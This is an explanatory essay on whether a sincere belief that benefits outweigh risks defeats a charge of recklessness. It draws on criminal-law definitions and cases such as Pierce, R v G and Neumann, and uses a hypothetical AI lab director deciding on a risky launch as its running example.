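# Whether a Sincere Belief That Benefits Outweigh Risks Defeats a Charge of Recklessness

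## What recklessness means and what the sincere belief is about

Recklessness is knowingly taking an unreasonable risk of harm. In criminal law it can turn a fatal accident into manslaughter, and in ordinary life it is a serious moral criticism. A person accused of it often replies that she considered the danger and honestly judged the risk worth taking. Whether that reply succeeds depends on which part of her belief is mistaken. If she honestly thought the danger was much smaller than it was, she may not have knowingly taken the risk she is accused of taking, although she may have been careless. If she knew how large the danger was but gave it unusually little weight, her honesty helps her much less, because her own opinion does not settle what is reasonable.

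### Intention, recklessness and negligence

Suppose a roofer is stripping a house beside a pavement and throws the old tiles to the ground. If he throws one at a passer-by to hurt her, he acts with intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law* defines a person as intending a result when it is one of his reasons for acting. If the roofer knows that people use the pavement and throws without looking because it is quicker, he is reckless. If it never occurs to him that someone might be below, though it would have occurred to any careful roofer, he is negligent. Negligence is failing to take the care a reasonable person would take, whether or not one noticed the risk.

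Many serious crimes require a mental element, or *mens rea*, of at least recklessness, so the line between recklessness and negligence can decide whether a defendant is convicted. The usual distinction is awareness, as the philosopher Alexander Greenberg explains in *Awareness and the Recklessness/Negligence Distinction* (2023). A reckless person knows that his conduct carries the risk, while a negligent person only ought to have known. Someone can be aware of a risk without consciously thinking about it at that moment. Greenberg gives the example of a driver who changes down a gear before a roundabout, aware that she needs to but without saying so to herself. An executive who read a risk assessment in March is normally still aware of the risk when she signs the order in June.

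Awareness is only half of recklessness, however. Driving always creates some risk, as the legal philosopher Antony Duff, in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, points out, and nobody is reckless merely for driving. The risk must also be unjustifiable, meaning that the value of the action does not make it reasonable to run. (The *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that the American Law Institute drafted, further requires a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave.)

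Showing that harm was unlikely is not enough to defeat a charge of recklessness. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion in the United States Supreme Court case *Borden v. United States* (2021) gives the example of a motorist speeding through a crowded area, who may be reckless even though the chance of hitting anyone is far below 50%. A reckless person also need not be callous, at least if recklessness is defined by awareness of the risk. Duff notes that such a person may regret the risk and hope that no harm comes of it. Some accounts define recklessness by attitude instead.

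### The legal charge and the moral one

A prosecutor who alleges recklessness has to name an offence and prove its elements beyond reasonable doubt. A moral critic doesn't have to do either, and the two can reach different verdicts about the same act. *Mens rea* is not enough for moral blame, since even a person who kills intentionally sometimes has an excuse, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes in its discussion of culpability. Someone may also deserve blame for gambling with other people's lives in a way that no statute forbids, or that no jury could be sure about.

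An honest belief might therefore defeat a legal charge of recklessness but not a moral one, or the reverse. When the accused builds AI systems, the legal question is also unsettled. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, describes the response of prosecutors and courts to harm from generative AI as uncertain.

### Subjective and objective tests

A court applying a subjective test looks at what the defendant actually believed or intended, while a court applying an objective test uses a standard of reasonableness that does not depend on what the defendant thought.

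Duff separates two uses of "objective" that are easily confused. One refers to what really happened. If a man picks up an umbrella that he thinks is his own but is actually Ian's, he subjectively takes his own umbrella and objectively takes Ian's. The other refers to the judgement of reasonable people. If a woman takes a risk that she thinks is reasonable but reasonable people think is unreasonable, she subjectively takes a reasonable risk and objectively takes an unreasonable one, even if she has made no mistake about the facts.

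The usual definition of recklessness combines a subjective test with an objective one. The first concerns what risk the defendant knew she was taking, and the second concerns whether it was reasonable to take it. The claim "I honestly believed it was all right" is therefore too vague to assess as it stands. It could mean that she believed the danger was slight, which bears on what she knew. It could also mean that she believed a grave danger was acceptable, but the objective test does not depend on her opinion about that.

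### Mistakes about facts and mistakes about values

John presses a button on the wall of a fitness centre, thinking it works the lights. It starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks her arm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) uses this case to distinguish several things a person can be unaware of: what he is doing, what will follow from it, its moral significance, and what else he could do. John's error about the button is a mistake of fact. Alvarez and Littlejohn, in *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, give other examples, such as serving sugar without knowing that somebody has added arsenic, or filling a friend's car from a petrol can that turns out to hold gin. They find little disagreement that a blameless mistake of this kind excuses the person who makes it.

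In a different version of the story, John knows what the button does, sees Mary on the treadmill, and thinks a good joke is worth a broken arm. He has the facts right, but he makes a mistake about values, because he misjudges how much Mary's arm matters compared with his amusement.

The distinction is easy to blur because John, in the original story, also had a false moral belief. He thought it was permissible to press the button, but only because he was wrong about what the button did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* call moral ignorance of that sort "impure", and call moral ignorance "pure" when no factual error lies behind it. One can often tell which kind it is by correcting the facts and watching what the person does. The original John takes his hand off the button once somebody tells him about the treadmill, while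 the joker presses it even though he already knows.

A belief that benefits outweigh risks usually consists of several factual beliefs and a moral judgement based on them.

### The director and the five parts of her belief

The director runs a laboratory that builds frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the time. She is hypothetical, but real developers have publicly acknowledged catastrophic risks and continue to build. She believes her next system has a 2% chance of causing mass death, and that the chance would be 10% without safeguards. She also thinks that if she stopped, a rival would build a comparable system with a 5% risk. She expects great benefits from her own system, judges them worth a 2% risk, and goes ahead. She is honest about all of this.

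She has estimated the danger numerically, so she was undeniably aware of it. The remaining question is whether it was reasonable to take the risk, and her view that it was has five parts.

A sincere belief may be about the size of the risk. A father who lets his children skate on a pond because he judges the ice thick enough could check by drilling a hole. The director's estimates of 10% and 2% are also beliefs about how likely a harm is, but she has no comparable way to check them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) distinguishes the failure rate of a technical component that has a long, well-documented record of use, which can be treated as known, from experts' estimates for a new type of component, which are uncertain and need continual updating. Her estimates are plainly of the second kind, so her 2% has much less evidence behind it than an equally exact-looking figure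 from an insurer's tables.

*The effect of precautions.* The same entry describes a factory hall with three safety valves, each of which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The chance that all three fail together is one in a billion only if the failures are independent, and they may not be, because one fire or one maintenance mistake could disable all three. An engineer who overlooks this may know how dangerous the boiler is but be wrong about how well the valves protect him from it.

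The director believes that the starting risk is 10% and that her safeguards remove four-fifths of it, leaving a residual risk of 2%. If the starting risk is 10% but the safeguards remove only half of it, the residual risk is 5%, and her system is no safer than the rival's. If the safeguards work as well as she believes but the starting risk is 20%, the residual risk is 4%. A critic would need different evidence to expose each error.

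A sincere belief that benefits outweigh risks can depend on what the person thinks will happen if they don't act. For example, after a dinner, a man who has drunk one glass of wine takes the car keys because he believes that his friend, who has drunk five, will otherwise drive. He may judge his own driving accurately and still be wrong about the friend, who was about to call a taxi. His belief about the friend is hard to check afterwards because taking the keys prevents the friend from making that choice.

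The director's belief about her rival has the same form, and the comparison of risks depends on it. Suppose that her going ahead would keep the rival from building. If the rival were certain to build in her absence, stopping would raise the risk from 2% to 5%. If the chance of that were only 40%, stopping would leave a risk of 2% (0.4 × 5%), the same as if she went ahead, and at any lower chance stopping would be safer. But the rival might build regardless of what she does. Her system would then replace nothing, and two independent risks of 2% and 5% would combine to about 6.9%. The claim "someone worse would do it" therefore depends both on the rival building if she stops and on the rival not building if she continues.

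The director could be correct about every danger and still be mistaken about the cures and prosperity she expects. Similarly, a parent might ask for antibiotics for a child's sore throat, knowing that they sometimes cause a bad reaction but not realizing that the infection is viral and the drug will do nothing for it. The director's expectation of benefits is also a prediction, as uncertain as her predictions of harm, though people seldom express it as a percentage.

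The belief that benefits outweigh risks includes a judgement about how to weigh them. Suppose a driver is late for a football match. He knows that children play on the street, roughly how likely he is to hit one if he speeds, and that speeding will save him about ten minutes. He thinks the time is worth the risk and accelerates. No measurement would correct him, because he is not mistaken about anything one could measure. The director's judgement that her benefits are worth a 2% chance of mass death is of the same kind. It includes views about how much a death counts against a cure, and about whether people who never agreed to the risk have a stronger complaint than people who did.

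Someone who believes that "the benefits outweigh the risks" can be wrong about how large the risks are or about whether the benefits justify them. One critic says that the real danger is 20%, not the director's 2%, and would withdraw the objection if she could prove her figure. Another accepts all of her figures but thinks a person is badly wrong to run a 2% risk of mass death for those benefits. Both agree that she should stop, but evidence about safeguards that fully satisfied the first critic would not change the second's mind.

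The four predictions are not completely separate from the weighing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk notes that critics have long complained of hidden values in risk assessments. It also shows how values can properly affect what one does with weak evidence. If mechanics suspect a serious defect in an aircraft engine but cannot confirm it, the airline does better to delay the flight than to wait for proof before acting. Suppose the director leaves an ambiguous test result out of her 2% estimate because it does not meet the standard for scientific publication. The estimate looks purely factual, but it rests partly on a choice about which mistake would be worse.

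### Sincerity, reasonableness and truth

The director's belief is sincere if she holds it. If she tells reporters 2% but privately thinks 15%, she has no sincere belief to plead. The belief is reasonable if the available evidence supports it, and true if it matches the facts. The *Model Penal Code* instead defines a reasonable belief as one that the person is neither reckless nor negligent in holding.

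A belief can be sincere and true without being reasonable. In an example by the philosopher Gideon Rosen, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, Dorfman wants to poison his wife and buys what he believes is arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling sugar under that name. Dorfman had no good reason to trust the chemist, but this time the powder is arsenic, and Mrs Dorfman dies. His belief was true by luck, which doesn't improve his grounds for holding it.

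A person can also sincerely believe in a risk that does not exist. Stark (2019), in *The Reasonableness in Recklessness*, discusses a law professor who takes his children to a conference in Tel Aviv although television reports have convinced him that the trip is dangerous. In fact, all the violence is in Ramallah, and the children are never in danger. Whether his belief is also reasonable depends on what the reports showed and how easily he could have learned more.

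The error that matters for the director is underestimating the risk. Suppose she sincerely believed the risk was 2% when the evidence on her desk pointed to 15%. Stark notes that a person who unreasonably underestimates a risk may be negligent instead of reckless. Her sincerity might then defeat the charge of recklessness as to the larger risk but expose her to a charge of negligence. She would still have to justify taking the 2% risk she admits she knew about.

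It is hard to call her 2% estimate true or false, because a single outcome is very little evidence either way. A catastrophe with a 2% chance still happens one time in fifty, and a launch with a 15% chance of catastrophe would probably go well. Her judges therefore have to examine the evidence she had and what she did with it.

Evidence does not support the director's weighing of benefits against risks in the same way it supports her forecast. She can provide test results for her safeguards, but not for the claim that everyone else should bear a 2% chance of mass death. Judging whether her weighing is reasonable requires a standard for how much danger one person may impose on others, and for what purpose.

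## How criminal law tests whether a risk was justified

Criminal codes usually state that standard in a single word, such as "unjustifiable" or "unreasonable", and leave juries to apply it. They differ on what the defendant must have been aware of and how far her conduct must fall below the standard. None of the four definitions below clearly makes her own approval of the risk decisive.

### Four definitions

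Under section 2.02(2)(c) of the Model Penal Code, a person is reckless about a result if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that his conduct will cause it. Disregarding the risk must also be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in his situation, given the nature and purpose of his conduct and "the circumstances known to him". What he consciously disregarded and what he knew are facts about his mind, while gross deviation is an objective standard. "Unjustifiable" seems to be an objective standard too, but because it follows "consciously disregards", it could be read to require that he know the risk is unjustifiable.

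Many American states have borrowed these words, often with changes. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Report No. 2* (2017), which drafts part of a new criminal code for the District, quotes a federal court that counted at least 24 state statutes following the Code's definitions of recklessness and negligence.

The English definition comes from *R v G* (2003), in which two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop. They expected the papers to burn out on the concrete, but the fire spread and caused about £1 million of damage. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, quashed their convictions and abandoned the broader definition it had adopted in *Caldwell*. It took its new wording from a 1989 draft criminal code, which Duff discusses. A person is reckless about a result if he knows that his conduct might cause it and if running that risk is unreasonable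 "in the circumstances known to him". Awareness and knowledge are again matters of the defendant's mind, but reasonableness is in a separate clause, and the wording doesn't suggest that he must know he is being unreasonable. The English test also omits the terms "substantial" and "gross deviation".

Section 5.4 of Australia's federal Criminal Code similarly requires that the defendant be aware of a substantial risk and that taking the risk be unjustifiable in the circumstances known to him or her. As in England, the prosecution does not have to prove a gross deviation.

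Canada's Criminal Code doesn't define recklessness generally, so the courts have defined it. *R v Zora* (2020) concerned a man on bail who failed to come to the door when the police called to check on him. The Supreme Court of Canada held that an accused person recklessly breaks a bail condition if he "perceived a substantial and unjustified risk" of breaking it and carried on. Here too, the wording implies that the accused must perceive that the risk is unjustified. But the court also listed considerations that bear on recklessness, including the social value of the risk and how easily the accused could have avoided it, and it would be strange to leave those to his own opinion.

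### The defendant's facts without the defendant's verdict

The phrase "circumstances known to him" is older than any of these definitions. *Knowledge, Risk, and Wrongdoing* (Johnson, 2011) traces it to *The Common Law* (1881) by Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice. Holmes saw that if a jury took every fact into account, no act would be merely risky. A bullet that missed was always going to miss, given the wind and the angle of the barrel. The jury therefore has to work from limited information, and Holmes chose the information the defendant had. He did not think the jury should also adopt the defendant's conclusions. When he upheld a doctor's manslaughter conviction in *Commonwealth v. Pierce* (1884), he refused to make liability depend on the "estimate formed by the actor personally".

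Suppose a ferry captain sails into a storm with a cracked hull, and passengers drown. If he knew about the crack and the forecast, the jury considers both and decides for itself how dangerous the crossing was. If he did not know about the crack, the jury leaves it out of that assessment. The jury does not start from his view that the fares were worth the danger in either case, because that view is a conclusion he drew from the circumstances rather than one of the circumstances.

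Lawyers disagree about how to judge the captain if he was mistaken about the circumstances. If he wrongly thought that a rescue boat was following him, the subjectivist view that Duff sets out is that the jury should judge him as if the boat were there. Johnson argues that the Code's word "known" rules this out, because nobody can know something false. He also notes that the drafters wrote "as he believes them to be" in other sections, such as the one on attempted crimes, but not here.

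Johnson's reading is closer to the wording, although he acknowledges that other scholars count mistaken beliefs among the known circumstances. Awkwardly, his reading could make the captain's crossing unjustifiable because of an error the captain could not have discovered. Johnson answers that the jury must separately decide whether the captain was blameworthy enough to deserve a conviction, and an innocent error could still lead it to acquit him.

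### Why subjectivists do not let the defendant do the weighing

Subjectivists hold that people should be criminally liable only for what they choose. They would acquit someone of recklessness if he failed to notice an obvious danger, but convict him if he noticed it and sincerely thought it acceptable. Duff explains that a person can choose only what she believes she is doing, so she does not choose a risk she has not noticed. But if she knows that her action might kill someone and does it anyway, she has chosen to risk killing, even if she approves of that choice.

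Duff gives the example of a man who attacks another driver for taking the parking place he wanted, and thinks this is reasonable. The man has made no mistake about the facts, since he knows whom he is hitting and why. If courts acquitted people like him because they thought they were justified, those with the least regard for others would be the freest to hurt them. Duff adds that the man's opinion cannot excuse him because it is the kind of fault the law condemns. Duff says the same of someone who thinks it reasonable to take an unreasonable risk.

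The example is easy because hardly anybody thinks a parking place is worth a beating. It shows that sincerity alone cannot make an action reasonable. It is less helpful when thoughtful people disagree about how to weigh the benefits and harms, as they might about a medical trial or a new technology, because the defendant's opinion is then less obviously a fault.

Jurors weigh the risk against the benefit themselves instead of relying on the defendant's opinion. Duff weighs the seriousness and probability of the harm against the value of the action. Running a small risk of minor injury can be reckless if the action has little value, while a surgeon may reasonably perform an operation that could well kill the patient if it offers the best chance of survival. *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness* (Robinson, 2003) describes the comparison as a balance of the values society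 gives to competing interests. The risks of using dynamite might be justified to build a hospital but not to entertain an explosives club. The club's members may sincerely prefer the explosion to the hospital, but their preference does not change its value to anyone else.

The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission notes that Alaska's courts have divided the comparison into four factors for cases in which someone has died. Jurors consider the social utility of the conduct, the size of the risk, what the defendant knew about the risk, and any precautions she took. They must determine what she knew about the risk, but they judge for themselves how useful her conduct was.

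### Must the defendant know that the risk is unjustifiable?

To be guilty of knowingly selling a stolen car, a defendant normally has to know that the car is stolen. If "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" works the same way, the defendant has to know that the risk is unjustifiable. A sincere belief that benefits outweigh risks would then defeat the charge, and the parking-place reasoning would not apply to recklessness.

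The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission lists three possible readings of the definition of recklessness. The defendant might need to be aware of some risk that was in fact substantial and unjustifiable, aware that the risk was substantial, or aware that it was both substantial and unjustifiable. The Commission concedes that the wording weakly favours the third reading, but it found no jurisdiction that appears to apply it and concluded that the drafters did not intend it. Its own draft avoids the ambiguity by requiring that the person "is aware of a substantial risk" and putting the objective standard in a separate clause.

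Much of the argument concerns the official Commentary, the American Law Institute's explanation of the Code. Simons (2003) observes in *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?* that the Commentary refers to awareness of a substantial risk but never plainly requires awareness that the risk is unjustifiable. One ambiguous passage directs the jury to consider the case as the actor perceived it, including how far he was aware of factors relating to the risk's "unjustifiability".

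The passage could mean that the defendant must have realized the risk was unjustifiable, but the word "factors" suggests otherwise. The ferry captain may know that his passengers are tourists, that none of them needs to cross today, and that the storm will be over by morning. These are all factors relating to unjustifiability, and he can know all of them and still think he should sail. On this interpretation, the passage repeats the rule that the jury may not hold a fact against the defendant if he did not know it.

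Treiman (1981), in *Recklessness and the Model Penal Code*, reaches the same conclusion. As Simons reports his view, the defendant must be aware that the risk is substantial but need not be aware that it is unjustifiable. Treiman accepts that the inquiry into justification is partly subjective, but only because the jury considers the circumstances known to the defendant. Simons agrees, but admits that the Commentary makes this clearer than the Code does. He recommends redrafting the Code. Some states have already done so by moving one word, so that the prosecution must prove "conscious and unjustifiable disregard" of a substantial risk.

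Simons imagines a speeding driver who sees a pedestrian and tells his passenger that he can probably avoid the man, but that the risk is worth taking anyway. A jury could easily take this as proof that the driver knew the risk was substantial. Simons thinks it implausible that the driver should be acquitted because he said the risk was worth taking. Someone who explains why a risk is worth taking has usually admitted knowing about it, so the explanation may help the prosecution more than the defence.

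Another difficulty is that, under section 2.02(9) of the Code, a defendant does not normally have to know that his conduct is an offence. Requiring him to know that a risk was unjustifiable would come close to requiring him to know that the law forbade him to take it. A defendant who lacked that knowledge would then have something very like the ignorance-of-law defence that the Code denies him.

The legal scholar Joshua Dressler disagrees and, according to Simons, would require proof that the defendant realized the risk was very likely unjustifiable. Simons's own reading of the Code gives this view some support. The drafters made recklessness the default requirement for criminal liability, and Simons thinks that decision expresses the liberal idea that guilt depends on a conscious choice to do wrong. A person who sees a risk but honestly thinks it is right to take it has not consciously chosen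 to do wrong, even if taking it is wrong.

Dressler's rule would fit that principle better than the usual interpretation of the Code, but it would be hardest to enforce against people who never doubt themselves. It would not protect every sincere defendant, because someone who thinks a risk is acceptable, but also thinks she is probably wrong about that, would be reckless under his test.

### What "gross deviation" protects

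Under the Model Penal Code, a jury that disagrees with how the defendant weighed the risks and benefits may still have to acquit. Robinson points out that disregarding a risk can be wrong without being the gross deviation that recklessness requires.

Suppose a farmer burns off dry grass on a breezy day in May to protect the village from a worse fire in August. He knows that the flames might reach his neighbour's barn, and they do. Half of the county's experienced fire officers would have lit the fire, and half would have waited for a calmer day. An American juror who agrees with the cautious half could think the risk unjustifiable and still find no gross deviation, since so many competent people would have done the same. In England, the charge would be criminal damage, to which *R v G* applies directly, and a juror who thought it unreasonable to light the fire would have to find the farmer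 reckless.

The difference may be smaller in practice, because an English juror might hesitate to call a choice unreasonable when half the experts would have made it. But an American juror can give the farmer the benefit of that disagreement on two questions instead of one.

The farmer is protected because his weighing of risk and benefit is reasonable, not because it is sincere. A man who lit the same fire because he loves flames, and who sincerely valued watching them above a barn, would be reckless in both countries because few reasonable people would share his weighing.

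A defendant's aims still matter. Under the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's draft, jurors deciding whether there was a gross deviation would consider how far the defendant intended to serve legitimate social interests and how likely she was to succeed. The farmer's honest attempt to prevent a larger fire therefore counts in his favour, but it counts for less if burning grass in May does little to prevent fires in August, however firmly he believes otherwise. The Commission treats justification as one part of this inquiry and leaves the word "unjustifiable" out of its definition.

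Because the Code compares defendants with a law-abiding person "in the actor's situation", a defendant might argue that her situation includes her values or her unusual hopefulness. The Commentary's discussion of negligence, which Robinson quotes, makes this difficult because it counts blindness or a sudden heart attack as part of someone's situation, but not heredity, intelligence or temperament. Simons notes that the Commentary also excludes "idiosyncratic personal values" when discussing a partial defence to murder that uses similar words.

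Robinson thinks the requirement of gross deviation makes acquittals ambiguous. An acquittal could mean that the farmer was right to light the fire, or that he was wrong but not badly enough to deserve a conviction, so his neighbours cannot tell from the verdict whether they may burn their own grass next year.

### The director under each definition

Suppose the director's system causes mass death and prosecutors charge her with an offence that requires only recklessness. She knew of a 2% risk, which meets the English requirement of awareness. The other definitions require a substantial risk, and Simons describes two readings of "substantial" in the Model Penal Code. The first sets a fixed minimum, such as 5%, whatever the harm. The director would then avoid conviction, but her rival, whose system carried a 5% risk, would not. Under the second reading, the minimum falls as the harm becomes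 graver.

Colorado's Supreme Court took the second approach in *People v. Hall* (2000), telling judges to consider how great the potential harm is as well as how likely. The court said that a person who points a revolver with one loaded chamber at someone's head and pulls the trigger takes a substantial risk of killing, although the chance is only one in six. By that test, a 2% chance of mass death is surely substantial. If a million people would die, the expected toll is 20,000. A fixed minimum probability would have the strange result that nobody could be reckless about a sufficiently unlikely catastrophe, however pointless the risk.

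The jury would next consider whether taking the risk was justifiable, starting from what the director knew, including her test results, her staff's warnings and the rival's published plans. If she was right to believe that going ahead would stop the rival, jurors could compare her 2% risk with the rival's 5% and may well decide that she acted reasonably. If she was wrong, a jury following Duff's subjectivist would still make that comparison, because she believed she would stop the rival. A jury following Johnson would disregard the false belief and weigh the 2% risk against the benefits of her system alone.

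If the jurors accept all of her forecasts but think that no expected cures could justify a 2% risk of mass death to people who never agreed to it, she is reckless under English and Australian law. Her sincere disagreement with them is not a circumstance known to her, so it is irrelevant.

Under the Model Penal Code, the jurors would also have to find a gross deviation. Her lawyers would try to show that many informed and conscientious people weigh the matter as she does, which would make her more like the farmer than the man who enjoys flames. The prosecution would reply that the possible harm is so large that even a modest error in weighing it is a gross deviation. Either argument could succeed. If hers did, she would be acquitted because other people agreed with her, and an equally sincere director with whom nobody agreed would lose.

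Canadian law is harder to apply. She would be acquitted on a literal reading of *Zora*, because she perceived a substantial risk but not an unjustified one. But if the court decides the social value of a risk, as the considerations listed in *Zora* suggest, she is in the same position as in England. Under Dressler's rule, she would escape liability if she privately considered her critics simply mistaken, but not if she suspected that they were probably right.

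### Why there are so few rulings

Courts have seldom had to decide whether a known risk was justified. Most people charged with recklessness were driving too fast, fighting or showing off, and had no benefit to weigh against the risk. In *The Queen v Crabbe* (1985), the defendant had driven a truck into a crowded motel bar in central Australia, killing five people. The High Court of Australia remarked that a surgeon who competently performs a dangerous but necessary operation commits no crime if the patient dies, even if the surgeon foresaw that death was probable. The court did not need to say how much social value would justify a given level of danger, because Crabbe's act had no social value.

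Section 5.4 of the Australian Code also treats whether a risk is unjustifiable as a question of fact. Juries answer that question without giving reasons, and their verdicts do not bind later juries, so even a long series of trials might produce no rule about how large a risk a given benefit can justify. Robinson makes the related complaint that American codes define culpable disregard of a risk without specifying which risks people may take. If the director asked her lawyers before the launch whether the law permits a 2% risk of mass death for the sake of new cures, they could show her the definitions but probably not a case that answers her question.

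## How courts and jurors have treated sincere risk-takers

A defendant who killed someone while trying to heal them can often say truthfully that he took the risk for the patient's own good. Courts have given that argument very different weight, partly because defendants in different cases honestly believed different things.

### Two healers in Massachusetts

In January 1809 Ezra Lovett of Beverly, Massachusetts, who had been at home with a cold for several days, sent for a travelling healer named Samuel Thompson. Thompson claimed to cure all fevers, "whether black, grey, green or yellow". He sweated Lovett under a blanket and gave him powdered lobelia, a plant that causes violent vomiting. He repeated the treatment over the following week, and Lovett grew weaker. One evening, when the powder failed to make Lovett vomit, Thompson gave him more, expecting it to work as a laxative. Lovett went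 into convulsions, which Thompson mistook for a nervous complaint, and died the next day.

In *Commonwealth v. Thompson*, prosecutors charged Thompson with murder after his patient, Lovett, died. The judges of the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court had little doubt that the treatment had killed Lovett, and they thought Thompson was plainly ignorant. They still told the jury that he was guilty of neither murder nor manslaughter if he honestly intended and expected to cure Lovett. They reasoned that manslaughter required an unlawful act, and that no law forbade a man to prescribe for a willing patient whom he honestly meant to help. The jury acquitted him.

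Under the judges' reasoning, a well-meaning healer could still be guilty of manslaughter. If Thompson had known, or had probable information, that the powder could kill, the jury could have attributed the death to "obstinate wilful rashness" and convicted him. The prosecutor said that earlier patients had died from the same treatment, but only one of his witnesses appeared, and that man testified that the powder had cured him.

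Thompson's honest belief was therefore a factual one, that lobelia would make Lovett better. Nobody proved that he knew of a deadly risk and judged it worth taking. Even this very lenient decision would give the director little help because, unlike Thompson, she knows of such a risk.

Seventy-five years later the same court heard the appeal of Franklin Pierce, who practised as a physician. He had kept a sick woman in kerosene-soaked flannels for about three days, with her consent, and the treatment killed her. A jury convicted him of manslaughter. Relying on *Thompson*, Pierce argued that the trial judge should have told the jury to acquit him if he honestly meant to cure her, "however gross his ignorance" of the remedy or the disease.

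In *Commonwealth v. Pierce*, Holmes accepted that recklessness in the moral sense is a state of mind, but denied that a manslaughter conviction required it. It was enough that the conduct would have been reckless in a person of ordinary prudence who knew the circumstances Pierce knew. Civil courts already used that external standard to decide who should pay for an accident. Holmes thought criminal courts had at least as much reason to use it, since criminal law sets general limits on conduct for everyone's safety. He refused to excuse acts that plainly endangered life "on the ground of good intentions alone".

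Holmes judged defendants by the circumstances they knew, but he held that Pierce's ignorance of the danger of kerosene did not excuse him. He reasoned that knowing a thing to be dangerous is the same as foreseeing how it will act, and that anyone who undertakes to treat the sick must foresee what common experience teaches. Pierce knew that the liquid was kerosene. He would not have been liable if he had used something that everyone except a specialist supposed to be harmless and had no warning about it. Holmes also noted that a sudden emergency might have changed the result, but there had been none.

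Pierce, like Thompson, believed his remedy would heal. Under most modern definitions of recklessness, though, a healer who did not realize that kerosene could harm a patient would be negligent at most.

Pierce may have had some idea of the danger, since one earlier patient had blistered and burned under the same treatment, though others had done well. The judges in *Thompson* had said that earlier "bodily hurt" to patients would have justified letting the jury consider manslaughter, so Pierce might have lost under the older rule too. Holmes remarked that the evidence might distinguish the two cases.

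### Parents who prayed

Eleven-year-old Kara Neumann died of untreated diabetes in Wisconsin on Easter Sunday 2008. The afternoon before, her mother, Leilani, found her pale, with thin blue legs. Leilani and her husband, Dale, believed that sickness had spiritual causes and that going to a doctor would put the doctor before God. They prayed, and Dale emailed like-minded friends asking for "emergency prayer". By that night, Kara could not walk or talk. A medical expert later testified that her condition has a 99.8% survival rate with treatment, and that her chances had remained high until well into the day she died.

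Separate juries convicted each parent of second-degree reckless homicide. In Wisconsin, that offence requires that the defendant create an unreasonable and substantial risk of death or great bodily harm and be aware of that risk. The trial judge sentenced each parent to 180 days in jail, to be served in yearly instalments, and ten years of probation. MPR News' *Parents' prayer death convictions upheld* (2013) reported that the state Supreme Court upheld the convictions six to one.

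On appeal, the parents first argued that Wisconsin's statutes had not given them fair notice that they could be criminally liable if Kara died. The majority rejected this argument. The parents also argued that their faith negated awareness of the risk. Leilani's lawyers had asked the trial judge to tell the jury that it must acquit her if she "believed that prayer would heal her daughter". He refused because the offence depended on whether she was aware of the risk, not on whether she believed in prayer. During deliberations in Dale's trial, the jurors asked whether his belief in faith healing meant that he was not liable, even though he knew to some degree that Kara was unwell.

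Chief Justice Shirley Abrahamson (2013), in *State v. Dale R. Neumann*, found no error in the refusal. The parents had argued that someone who thinks prayer is the best treatment cannot also be aware that relying on it is causing a death. Abrahamson replied that the statute requires only awareness of having created the risk, not awareness of causing death. A person can believe that a treatment is the best available and still know that the patient may die, as people who consent to heart surgery usually do.

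The reply works less well against a parent who is certain that prayer cannot fail, because she thinks no danger remains. Abrahamson's opinion quotes the criminal law scholar Wayne LaFave, who wrote that an honest belief in the superiority of prayer might mean that a defendant lacks the awareness of risk that some convictions require. The opinion does not reject this view, but it holds that the ordinary instructions on awareness were adequate. Dale's lawyer had also argued to the jury that his client's faith was sincere. Jurors could therefore treat his faith as evidence that he was unaware of the danger, but it did not entitle him to an acquittal.

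"We sincerely believed in prayer" could also have meant several things. Dale testified that death was never on their minds. If that was true, they believed the danger was slight, which would have defeated the charge. But the jury also heard that Kara had been in a coma-like state for 12 to 14 hours, and that when a friend said he would take his own daughter to hospital, Dale answered that the idea had crossed his mind. Leilani told Kara's grandmother that God would heal her, which was a belief about the effect of the remedy. She also refused to give Kara a rehydration drink because it would take the glory away from God, which was closer to a judgement about values. On such judgements, Abrahamson quoted a 1944 United States Supreme Court decision, which said that parents may be free to become martyrs themselves, but not to make martyrs of their children.

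Justice David Prosser dissented. Wisconsin's child-abuse statute exempted parents who treated a child through prayer, and he thought this left the Neumanns without fair notice that the homicide statute applied to them. He also doubted that the danger was as plain as the majority suggested, citing an earlier Wisconsin case in which a hospital doctor had missed the same illness in a five-year-old. The majority answered that the severity of the symptoms and the parents' awareness of it mattered, and that the parents did not need to know the diagnosis.

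### When the offence requires knowledge

Federal prosecutors accused two doctors, Xiulu Ruan and Shakeel Kahn, of running what the legal news site JD Supra calls "pill mills". Federal law makes it a crime to dispense controlled drugs "knowingly or intentionally", except as authorized. A prescription is authorized only if the doctor issues it for a legitimate medical purpose in the usual course of professional practice. Juries convicted both men, and judges sentenced them to decades in prison.

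In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court set aside the appeal rulings that had upheld the doctors' convictions. It held that once a doctor produces some evidence that he was authorized, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he knew he was acting without authority or intended to do so. The government had proposed a weaker requirement, under which a doctor would escape conviction only if he had made an objectively reasonable effort to practise properly. The Court rejected this standard because it would make guilt depend on the mind of a hypothetical "reasonable" doctor. The Court was also not persuaded by the government's warning that bad doctors would defend themselves by claiming odd views of their own authority.

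A doctor with an honest but unreasonable belief therefore has a defence to this charge that Pierce did not have to his, because the offences differ. Congress wrote "knowingly or intentionally" into the drug statute, and the U.S. Supreme Court applied those words to the absence of authority because authority separates a lawful prescription from a serious crime. If a patient died of an overdose and prosecutors charged reckless homicide instead, the doctor's sincere belief that he was prescribing properly would not normally help him.

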